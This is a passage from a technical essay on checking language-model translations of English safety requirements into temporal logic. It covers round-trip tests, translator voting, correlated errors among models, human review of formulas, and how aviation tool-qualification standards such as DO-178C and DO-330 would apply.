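They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model to judge a formula from the English alone, with equivalence to the references as the training signal. It detected non-equivalent formulas with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for agreement among five samples. On a set of disputed cases, its AUROC was 0.907 when scored against the reference, but 0.679 when scored against the reading preferred by a panel of language models. The model had learned the references' conventions better than how a reader would interpret the English.

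### Translating back and again

Amrollahi and colleagues have a model translate an English rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula, with no memory carried over between steps. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the statute.

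When a rule fails, a model identifies which of the three steps went wrong and repairs that step. When each model diagnosed its own work, 79–86% of the rules then passed. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

A pass is weaker evidence that the first formula is correct than these figures suggest. If the second and third steps work perfectly, the two formulas are always equivalent, even if the first one is wrong. For example, formula C becomes "whenever the door opens, the arm eventually stops", and a competent translator turns that sentence back into C. So as models get better at the later steps, the test catches fewer mistakes in the first. Repairing the third step adds to the problem, because it makes the formulas match without changing the first one, which is the one the team will use.

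Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the round trip can end in a wrong formula, and they used a separate small language model to compare the original English with the reconstructed English. Across all models and repair methods, it found a serious mismatch in 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. A failed round trip is therefore a reason for suspicion, but the small model also makes mistakes on legal text. When Singh and colleagues used a round trip to detect non-equivalent formulas, its AUROC was only 0.578. Comparing two translations made directly from the original English is a better test, because a mistake in one isn't carried into the other.

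### Unanimity or a majority

Suppose that three translators are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. All three are right for 73% of requirements, and at least two are right for 97%. For 50 requirements, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 36 | 0.05 |
| Two of three agree | 49 | 1.4 |

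The upper limits assume that translators who are wrong about a requirement all return equivalent formulas. If the translators share misreadings, both rules will accept more wrong formulas than these limits.

In Amazon's test, requiring two matching translations instead of three increased approvals by 26 and wrong approvals by 4. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, which has to answer within seconds. A team writing a safety specification translates each requirement once and relies on the formula for years, so it has time to have a person check the 14 or so requirements whose translations don't all match.

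Majorities can also add surprisingly little. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, use equivalence groups to choose training data for a small translator. A large model translates each problem ten times, and a solver groups the results. The entropy of the groups measures how evenly the translations are spread:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share in group i. It is 0 if all ten agree, 0.33 for a split of nine to one, and 0.69 for five to five. When entropy is low, the method takes a formula from the largest group. When it is medium, the large model chooses between the two largest groups. When it is high, the method merges the top two translations or drops the problem.

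The small model trained on these choices was right on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, against 39.9% for ordinary distillation. But when the researchers sampled ten translations from such a model, a translation from the largest group was correct 25.9% of the time, barely better than one picked at random (24.1%). One of the two largest groups contained a correct formula 30.6% of the time. So in many of the cases where the largest group was wrong but the sample included a correct formula, that formula was in the second-largest group. A majority vote would discard it, but someone shown a trace that distinguishes the two groups could notice it.

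Requiring all the translations to agree leaves more for people to check when the text is difficult. Saha and colleagues ran two models, each at two settings, on the robot instructions from Sundarsingh and colleagues, which average nine words, and on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. All four formulas were equivalent for 87% of the instructions but for only 25% of the sections, so requiring full agreement would have sent three-quarters of the sections to a person.

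Their system tries to resolve the disagreements automatically. It builds one automaton for the traces that only one formula accepts and another for the traces that only the others accept, and takes a few examples from each. A language model judges whether the law is meant to allow each example. The translators then receive these judgements and one another's formulas, and translate again. On the benchmarks, this loop changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +5.4 points compared with the same models without it. The translators converged on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections of the Virginia laws. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt, because the translators have had access to each other's answers.

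No reference formulas exist for these laws, so human raters looked at one trace that each formula forbids and judged whether it broke the law. They confirmed that it did for 89 of 106 formulas. This test can expose a formula that is too strong, but not one that is too weak, because the raters never see a trace that the formula allows. One of the paper's showcase formulas appears to be too weak. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, stop, and stay there until it has passed. The formula puts an F in front of the stopping condition to represent "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". Read literally, the formula allows a driver to ignore the ambulance and park at the side of the road an hour later, the same mistake as in formula C.

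## Whether language-model translators make the same mistakes

When two translators return equivalent formulas, either both are right or both have made the same mistake, and comparing the formulas doesn't show which. The value of their agreement therefore depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with programs written by separate teams.

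### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. The case for the method assumes that versions fail independently. Under that assumption, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 should both fail on only one in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more alongside a heavily tested reference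 program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their separate failure rates, two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 126 times if they had failed independently. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and students at both universities made them.

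Knight and Leveson blame the shared errors on misconceptions the programmers had in common. They reject a vague specification as the cause because an earlier experiment had already exposed the document's ambiguities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements. If language-model translators behave similarly, writing clearer English will remove only some of their shared errors.

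### Why separate versions fail together

An explanation that needs no contact between the programmers comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might have been hired whose version would fail on input x. For a programmer picked at random, the chance of failure on a random input is the average of θ(x). For two programmers picked separately, the chance that both versions fail is the average of θ(x)², so

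P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, however strictly the teams are kept apart. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with an invented but plausible distribution, in which an average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to get the failure rate of a majority vote below 10⁻⁹, but under their model it takes seventeen.

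For translators, the requirements take the place of the inputs. Suppose that a tenth of the requirements are hard, and that 41% of translators would get each hard requirement wrong and 1% would get each easy one wrong. The overall error rate is then 5%. Two translators chosen separately are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7% of the requirements, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

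Voting can make errors more likely on a hard requirement. If 60% of translators would wrongly write U for the "until" in the arm requirement, a majority of three chooses U about 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more translators vote.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions made by deliberately different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method then has its own θ, and the chance that both fail is

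P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' average failure rates. A covariance can be negative. As Littlewood notes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, forced diversity can therefore in theory do better than independence. Suppose half of a project's requirements contain "until". One translator gets 9% of those wrong and 1% of the others, and a second translator has the opposite weakness. Each has an error rate of 5%, but both are wrong on only 0.09% of the requirements. The benefit comes entirely from their finding different requirements hard. Two methods that look different but stumble over the same sentences have no such advantage.

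### Errors that language models share

The largest body of evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

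Models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer, and one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

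Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting wrong options by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They ran 38 models on ten groups of benchmarks and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts had in common. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, average shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A team could use this measurement to choose translators that fail together less often, but some shared failures would remain.

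*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. With only two options, any two judges that are both wrong have made the same error. The errors of ten open-weight judges had an average correlation ρ of 0.21. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges, the ten had the statistical weight of about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different providers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

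If two translators each get a share p of requirements wrong, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share p² + ρp(1 − p). The table shows how often both would be wrong if each erred on 5% of requirements and their errors were as correlated as the judges'.

| Correlation of errors | Judges with this correlation | Both translators wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (independence) | 0.25% |
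| 0.07 | One frontier judge and one open-weight judge | 0.6% |
| 0.21 | Ten open-weight judges, average pair | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | Frontier judges from three providers | 2.9% |

Changing the provider, prompt or training run did little to make the judges more independent. Frontier judges from different providers had about the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40). Giving two judges different styles of prompt made no difference on the main dataset. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, so adding the second was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

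Writing a program from a specification resembles translation more than judging answers does. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, which produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

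Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 to 131. However, a formula counts as wrong if it misjudges even one trace, so the share of programs with any failure is a fairer comparison. That share fell less, from 44% for single programs to 32% for groups of three. The groups that failed did so on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that voting removed isolated mistakes but did not remove one widely shared mistake.

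*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, that share was only 24%. Shared failures were more common on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. This suggests that models may also make the same mistakes when translating into temporal logic, because A and B differ only in the boundary case where the operator never comes.

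Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of the pattern in the multiple-choice and judging studies. This may be because a program can be wrong in countless ways, whereas a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. Translation resembles both tasks, since a formula can take any form but a short requirement may have only one or two tempting mistranslations. It would therefore be unwise to assume that better translators will share either more or fewer errors.

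None of these tasks is translation into logic, but two tests of translators come closer. In the STL benchmark, more than half of GPT-5.2's errors, by the benchmark's standard, were unanimous across all five attempts, so repeating the translation would not have exposed them. In Amazon's test, 10 of the 27 wrong approvals remained when three models' translations had to agree. If the models had made errors independently at that rate, practically none would have remained. Some of the 10 may come from mistakes in the machine-written policy that all three translators used.

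### How much a second translator can remove

Let p be each translator's error rate and β the share of its errors that are common-cause, meaning that the other translator makes the same mistake for the same reason. With p = 5% and β = 30%, the two return the same wrong formula for about

β × p = 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%

of requirements. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25%, and the comparison would miss an error only when they also happened to return equivalent formulas, so 0.25% is an upper limit. In a project with 50 requirements, the common-cause errors amount to 0.75 undetected wrong formulas on average, compared with at most 0.125 under independence.

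A second translator is still useful, because about 1.6% of the formulas on which the two agree are wrong, compared with 5% of the formulas from either one alone. But if the common cause affects every translator, adding a third or even a tenth does not reduce the 1.5% error rate from that cause. A project with 50 requirements needs an error rate of 0.1% per formula, which would require a β of 2%. Even the least correlated pair of judges in the table corresponds to a β of about 12%.

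Improving each translator doesn't necessarily reduce the mistakes they share, either. Suppose that better prompts reduce p from 5% to 2%, but only by removing mistakes that the translators didn't share. The rate of shared mistakes stays at 1.5%, so β rises from 30% to 75%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Tuning two translators on the same examples could make them less diverse too.

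The calculation also assumes that the team finds the error whenever the translators disagree. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same root cause. Different wrong formulas can share a root cause too. If one translator returns C and the other returns H, the comparison shows a disagreement, but both formulas let the arm stop late, and the engineer who settles the disagreement may choose C and miss the error.

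### Where the shared mistakes come from

Some shared mistakes come from ambiguity in the English requirement. The arm requirement doesn't settle whether a reset counts if it comes at the moment the door opens, so every translator has to guess. Comparing the translations reveals the ambiguity only if their guesses differ. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle, and the versions written by one Gemini model used a different method from the reference program's. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in borderline cases.

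A translator can get "until" wrong even when the intent is clear. If it was trained on explanations of LTL that leave out W, it can easily learn to write U every time. Like the students' mistake with cosines, this is a natural shortcut that fails in one kind of case. Two models from competing companies can both learn it, because they were probably trained on many of the same textbooks and papers.

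A shared prompt can also pass on errors. If its worked examples always use U, every translator that receives them will tend to do the same, just as a bad definition in a shared vocabulary affects all of them. Rewording the instructions corrects neither problem. In the programming study, mixing prompt styles raised the benefit of voting among five programs only from 42% to 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

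How much training contributes is harder to establish because companies rarely publish their training data. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause, preference training, in which developers train a model on preferences between answers. When they trained three open-weight models this way, the average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. So preference training alone probably doesn't explain why frontier models share so many errors.

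### Making the translators differ

Pairing a strong model with a weak one, rather than with another strong one, reduces shared errors only modestly. The errors of a strong and a weak model have a correlation of only 0.07, but the weak model is wrong far more often. In the judging study, the three frontier models from different providers were wrong about 8% of the time and the open-weight models about 34%. At those average rates, two frontier judges would both be wrong in 4.8% of cases, and a frontier judge and an open-weight judge in about 3.6%. The mixed pair would also disagree in 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for two frontier judges, and people would have to resolve the extra disagreements.

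Using a different model family does not guarantee independence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) replaced the model that audits evidence in a fact-checking system with one from another family. The verdicts that passed the audit did not become more accurate or more independent of a separate judge's verdicts.

A rule-based parser differs more fundamentally because it accepts only sentences in a restricted form of English and turns each form into a fixed formula template. Whoever writes the rules decides once what "until" means. If they choose W, the parser will disagree with a language model whenever the model writes U. If they choose U, the parser will agree with the model's mistake every time. The parser also can't process most requirements as engineers write them, so a person or a language model has to rephrase them first.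 If a model changes "must stop" to "shall eventually stop", the parser will produce C.

The second translator could also write in a different logic. In first-order logic, with explicit variables for time, the arm requirement becomes: for every time t at which the door opens and every time u from t onwards, if nobody has pressed reset between t and u inclusive, the arm is stationary at u. This means the same as A, and a program can rewrite A in that form using the definitions of LTL's operators. First-order logic removes one source of error because it has no "until" operator, but a translator that misses the urgency of "must stop" will miss it in any logic.

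Experience with programs also suggests caution. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used three specification languages, but they regarded the independence of the specifications as "syntactic only" because one person had written all three. They describe a better precedent in which researchers wrote two independent formal specifications and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote the programs.

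In translation from examples, a person who knows the cell well labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program searches for a formula that fits the labels. The program never reads the English sentence, so it can't misread "until". Its mistakes come from missing examples. If nobody labels a run in which the arm stops late, C fits the labels as well as A does and is shorter, so the program may well return C. If a language model reads the English requirement and labels the runs, its misreadings end up in the labels.

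All of these methods except translation from examples still start from the same sentence. To catch an error in the sentence itself, the second translator needs a separate English source, such as the hazard analysis (the document that lists how the cell could injure people). Suppose it says that the arm must never move while the door is open. The translation is

G(door_is_open → stop)

Comparing the new formula with C produces a run in which the door is open and the arm is still moving, even if every translator of the original sentence wrote C. But correct translations of different documents are rarely equivalent, so most comparisons will leave a question for a person to answer. Here the new formula also disagrees with A. A program would show a run in which the operator presses reset while the door is still open and the arm starts moving again, which every faithful translation of the original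 requirement would allow.

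## Whether people can check the formula instead

Many of the methods so far end with a question for a person. A team could instead go straight to a person and have a competent engineer confirm every formula. The engineer would then replace the translator in the trusted base, because the translator's output would be checked. Level 5 of the guaranteed safe AI ladder involves the same exchange. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often reviewers notice that a formula is wrong.

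### Reading a specification

Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, but they seldom test this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made the claim about temporal logic, and none had tested its specifications on anyone other than its authors.

They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. For each position, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. They earned money for each correct answer.

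Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. People were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. The second kind of error is the dangerous one, because those specifications correspond to formulas that are too weak. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

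Replacing the symbols with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested whether people do better if they have to show their work. Fifty-five people judged ten specifications each, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid". In two of the three groups, people had to draw three paths that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met it and lost before answering "invalid". These groups scored 66% and 67%, against 62% for a control group that drew nothing. The difference wasn't significant, although drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people took. Unlike in the first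 experiment, participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones.

Drawing paths that met the specification could even mislead people. In the group that got no feedback on its paths, wrong answers about invalid specifications tended to come with such paths. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A reviewer of formula C likewise needs to look for the worst behaviour the formula allows.

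### Reading, writing and judging single runs

The game required people to work out every consequence of a specification, which is harder than comparing a formula with a sentence. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) put simpler questions about LTL to students on an applied logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before. The table shows how often they were wrong.

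| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row comes from dividing the number of answers that showed a misconception by the total, so the true error rates may be slightly higher. The tasks also used different questions, and someone who guesses about a trace is right half the time. Still, all three groups found reading easier than writing. That favours having people review formulas, but even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven.

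Reviewing a translation with traces is easier than the task in the last row, because a program evaluates the formula and the reviewer judges only the run. The reviewer needs to understand the robot cell but doesn't need to know LTL.

### What each kind of answer proves

An easier question also settles less.

| Reviewer's answer | What follows if the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| "This formula says what we want" | The formula is right about every run |
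| "This run is unacceptable", when the formula accepts it | The formula is wrong, because it allows too much |
| "This run is fine", when the formula rejects it | The formula is wrong, because it forbids too much |
| Any answer that matches the formula's verdict | The formula is right about this run |
| Any answer about a run on which two formulas differ | At least one of the two formulas is wrong |

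*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) is based on the last row. It needs only one trace per comparison because either answer rules out one of the formulas. It searches short traces first, which are probably the easiest for people to judge.

The surviving formula can still be wrong. Suppose the reviewer must choose between B and C, and the program shows a run in which the arm stops at once and the operator never comes. B rejects this run and C accepts it. The reviewer correctly says that the run is fine, which eliminates B and leaves C, the more dangerous of the two. If the program had shown a run in which the arm stops one step late, the reviewer would have eliminated C and kept B. A program should therefore keep testing the last formula, using both runs that the formula accepts and runs that it rejects, and must be able to finish with no formula.

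A distinguishing trace also cannot reveal a flaw that all the candidates share. In the system built by Saha and colleagues, candidates pass the trace checks automatically if they are all equivalent.

### Choosing between candidates

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested this approach on people. Their tool, PICK, takes several candidate formulas and repeatedly shows the user two examples. Where possible, it chooses examples that satisfy some candidates but not others. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK drops a candidate after two answers contradict it. In early trials one contradiction was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate.

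The first two experiments used regular expressions and access policies, with 50 crowdworkers in each group. One group chose from a list of candidates by reading them, and two groups judged examples in PICK, either with or without the list in view. These are the average shares of correct outcomes:

| | Reading the candidates | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions (4 problems) | 40% | 64% | 70% |
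| Access policies (3 problems) | 44% | 65% | 67% |

At least one PICK group did significantly better than the readers on five of the seven problems. In the problem most relevant to safety, none of the candidates was correct. Only 26% of the readers recognised this, and 64% chose a wrong expression. Among PICK users, 66–70% eliminated every candidate.

In the LTL experiment, 50 people who weren't expected to know any LTL worked on three problems without seeing a formula. They ended with the correct formula 56% of the time. Prasad and colleagues compare this with 43–44% for people with LTL training in two earlier studies. But the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while PICK's candidates always included the correct one, so the comparison doesn't show that novices with PICK are better reviewers than experts.

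The other 44% of attempts failed even though the correct formula was available. Liu and colleagues' tests of Monty leave out this kind of failure because their simulated user always answered correctly.

### How many wrong formulas remain

Suppose there are N requirements, the translator gets a share p of them wrong, and the reviewer detects a share d of the wrong formulas. If the team correctly repairs everything the reviewer detects, the average number of wrong formulas left is

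N × p × (1 − d)

For a project with 50 requirements and independent errors:

| Translator's error rate | Reviewer detects | Wrong formulas left, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 60% | 3.4 | 97% |
| 17% | 90% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 5% | 60% | 1 | 64% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05 | 5% |

The 17% is the error rate of the best model in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, and the other rates are hypothetical. Only the last row reaches the earlier target of 95% confidence that all 50 formulas are right. If the translator got 5% of formulas wrong, the reviewer would have to detect 98% of the errors to reach that target.

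The experiments don't give a value of d for an engineer who reviews translations, but they suggest that 90% would be optimistic for someone who only reads the formulas. The proportion of wrong formulas matters too. Half of the specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment were invalid, whereas someone reviewing a translator that gets 5% of formulas wrong sees about nineteen correct formulas for every wrong one. Seeing so few errors could strengthen the habit of approving, though Siu and colleagues didn't test this.

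### Why reviewers miss what translators get wrong

The calculation treats every error as equally easy to detect, but Greenman and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. People's most common mistake when writing formulas was to leave out a G, while in reading them they more often added a G that wasn't there. If a translator leaves out the G and returns D, a reviewer who adds it back can read D as A and miss the error.

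About half of the 57 students also confused U with W, the two operators for "until". Some, for example, read a formula with U as though its right-hand side need never come true. A reader who did this would think B means exactly what the arm requirement says. If a translator writes U for every "until", a reviewer who reads every U as W will not notice when the formula needed W.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that language models may have absorbed such misconceptions from people. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

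Suppose the translator gets 2.5 of the 50 formulas wrong on average. Of these, 1.5 are "until" errors, which the reviewer detects 10% of the time, and the rest are other slips, which the reviewer detects 90% of the time. That leaves 1.35 + 0.1 = 1.45 wrong formulas. A second reviewer with the same detection rates lowers the number only to about 1.2. The team might also overestimate its reviewers if it tests them with planted errors of which only one in ten involves "until". The reviewers would detect 82% of the planted errors, so the team would expect 0.45 wrong formulas to remain after one review, less than a third of the real number.

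Models that review their own work also miss errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications for 527 programming problems and then judged them. Test cases showed that 191 were wrong, and the model had approved 49 of those (26%). The experiment had no independent judge, so it can't show how many of the 49 the model approved because it repeated its original misreading.

A fluent explanation may make errors even harder to notice. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on other reasoning tasks in which fluent explanations made wrong conclusions particularly hard to reject, and people grew more confident after accepting bad advice. If a model returns C with the explanation "the arm stops when the door opens and stays stopped until reset", a busy reviewer may compare the explanation with the requirement and never read the formula.

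Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions written by a model, and used the findings to improve their prompt. This design addresses whether descriptions help people understand a formula. Testing whether descriptions also help people reject a mistranslation would need formulas that don't match their requirements.

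### The case for audit

People who favour auditing reply that a specification is usually far shorter than the system it describes, and that reviewers can be trained and given tools.

In the first capture-the-flag experiment, neither the length nor the nesting of a specification significantly predicted whether people were right, though the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols. A short specification is still easier to review than the controller's code, although neither capture-the-flag study compared the two.

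The case for training is stronger. Most participants in those studies were members of the public who had received a brief tutorial, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their accuracy figures directly to real validation work. They also describe earlier studies of the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy best. A short course helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, so it probably isn't enough to train a reliable reviewer. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs already involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

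Tools are the best-supported way to help people check a formula. PICK improved results for people with no special training, and it replaces the question they answer badly with one they answer better. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalises dangerous driving situations in signal temporal logic, describes using a debugger that produces examples for a formula. The researchers say it was useful even to people with a background in logic, like themselves, but they didn't measure the effect. Interactive editors may also help, as may back-translation if a fixed rule, rather than a language model, produces the English.

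Judging examples also takes little time. In PICK's LTL experiment, people who reached the correct formula needed a median of 8 to 16 judgements per problem. At that rate, 50 requirements would take 400 to 800 judgements, or three to seven hours at half a minute each. A team could use several reviewers and still spend less time than labelling 999 reference translations would take.

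## What software tool qualification standards would require of a translator

If people check every formula, a team loses much of the time that a translator saves. Makers of aircraft and cars have faced the same trade-off with compilers, code generators and test tools. Their safety standards define when engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it each time, and tool qualification is the process of establishing that a tool meets those conditions. The main standards are older than today's language models, so where a translator fits in them is debatable.

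### When a tool needs qualification

The most detailed rules come from aviation. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) states this rule, but it comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group that doesn't speak for regulators. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, gives the same rule and explains that its purpose is to ensure the tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

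How much qualification a tool needs depends partly on what an error in it could do. DO-178C has three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the team uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development process.
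- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

The other factor is the software level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do. Together they determine the tool qualification level (TQL):

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
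| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These values come from Cofer, who worked for the avionics company Rockwell Collins. They match those in the *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a company that sells test tools.

A companion document, DO-330, defines what each level requires. By the Forum's count, TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5, the team writes down what it needs the tool to do (the "tool operational requirements") and tests the tool against that list, without needing to know how it was built. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's developer also has to supply evidence, and the tool's requirements must describe every function it contains (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*). According to Cofer, a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 has to meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical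 software itself. It's hard to see how anyone could do this for a network with billions of learned weights.

### What DO-333 asks about formalised requirements

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, covers proofs and the formulas behind them. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) lists three general requirements: every notation must have an exact syntax and meaning, the analysis method must be sound, and the team must describe and justify its assumptions. A proof of formula C can meet all three requirements.

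A separate item, "requirement formalization correctness", covers the translation. In Cofer's example, a cockpit display software project, engineers wrote requirements as English "shall" statements and then expressed each in CTL, another temporal logic. Independent reviewers checked the CTL against the English. Model checking of 563 properties found 98 errors, but Cofer doesn't report how many mistranslations the reviewers found or missed.

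DO-333 also has requirements that apply to the whole set of formulas. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022) includes an item on whether somebody has independently checked the formal model for conflicts. A solver can help with that check, although VERIMED's consistency audit caught none of the 64 planted faults.

The team must also have specified the input conditions that produce each output. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C to formulate and verify Low-Level Requirements from a DO-178C compliant Avionics Project* (2015) shows why this matters with a temperature check whose English specification had a subtle flaw that the formal version shared. A reviewer who only compared the two would have found no mismatch. For the arm, the team would have to specify when movement is allowed at all, since formula A covers only the time between the door's opening and the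 reset.

### Three uses of a translator

If the robot arm's controller were level A aircraft software, the team's use of the formula would determine whether the translator needs qualification, and at what level.

In the least demanding use, the translator drafts formulas and an independent reviewer compares each one with the English. The translator needs no qualification under DO-330 because people verify its output. It does the work of the engineers who wrote the CTL statements in Cofer's project, and they needed no such qualification either.

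A certifier could still object that using a translator leaves only the reviewer to read the requirement closely. An engineer writing the formula would also have read it closely, and might have stopped at "until" to ask what happens if the operator never comes. The exemption also depends on a review of every formula. If the team checks only ten out of fifty, the other forty are unverified.

The second use is to supply the property for a proof that replaces tests. The prover is easy to classify. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives a proof tool whose results justify dropping certain tests as an example under criterion 2, which means TQL-4 for level A software. The translator is harder to place because it neither writes the software nor verifies it. There is a case for each criterion:

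- Criterion 2 fits if the translator and the prover count as one tool, with English going in and a verdict coming out. A wrong formula makes this combined tool miss an error, and the team uses the verdict to justify dropping tests.
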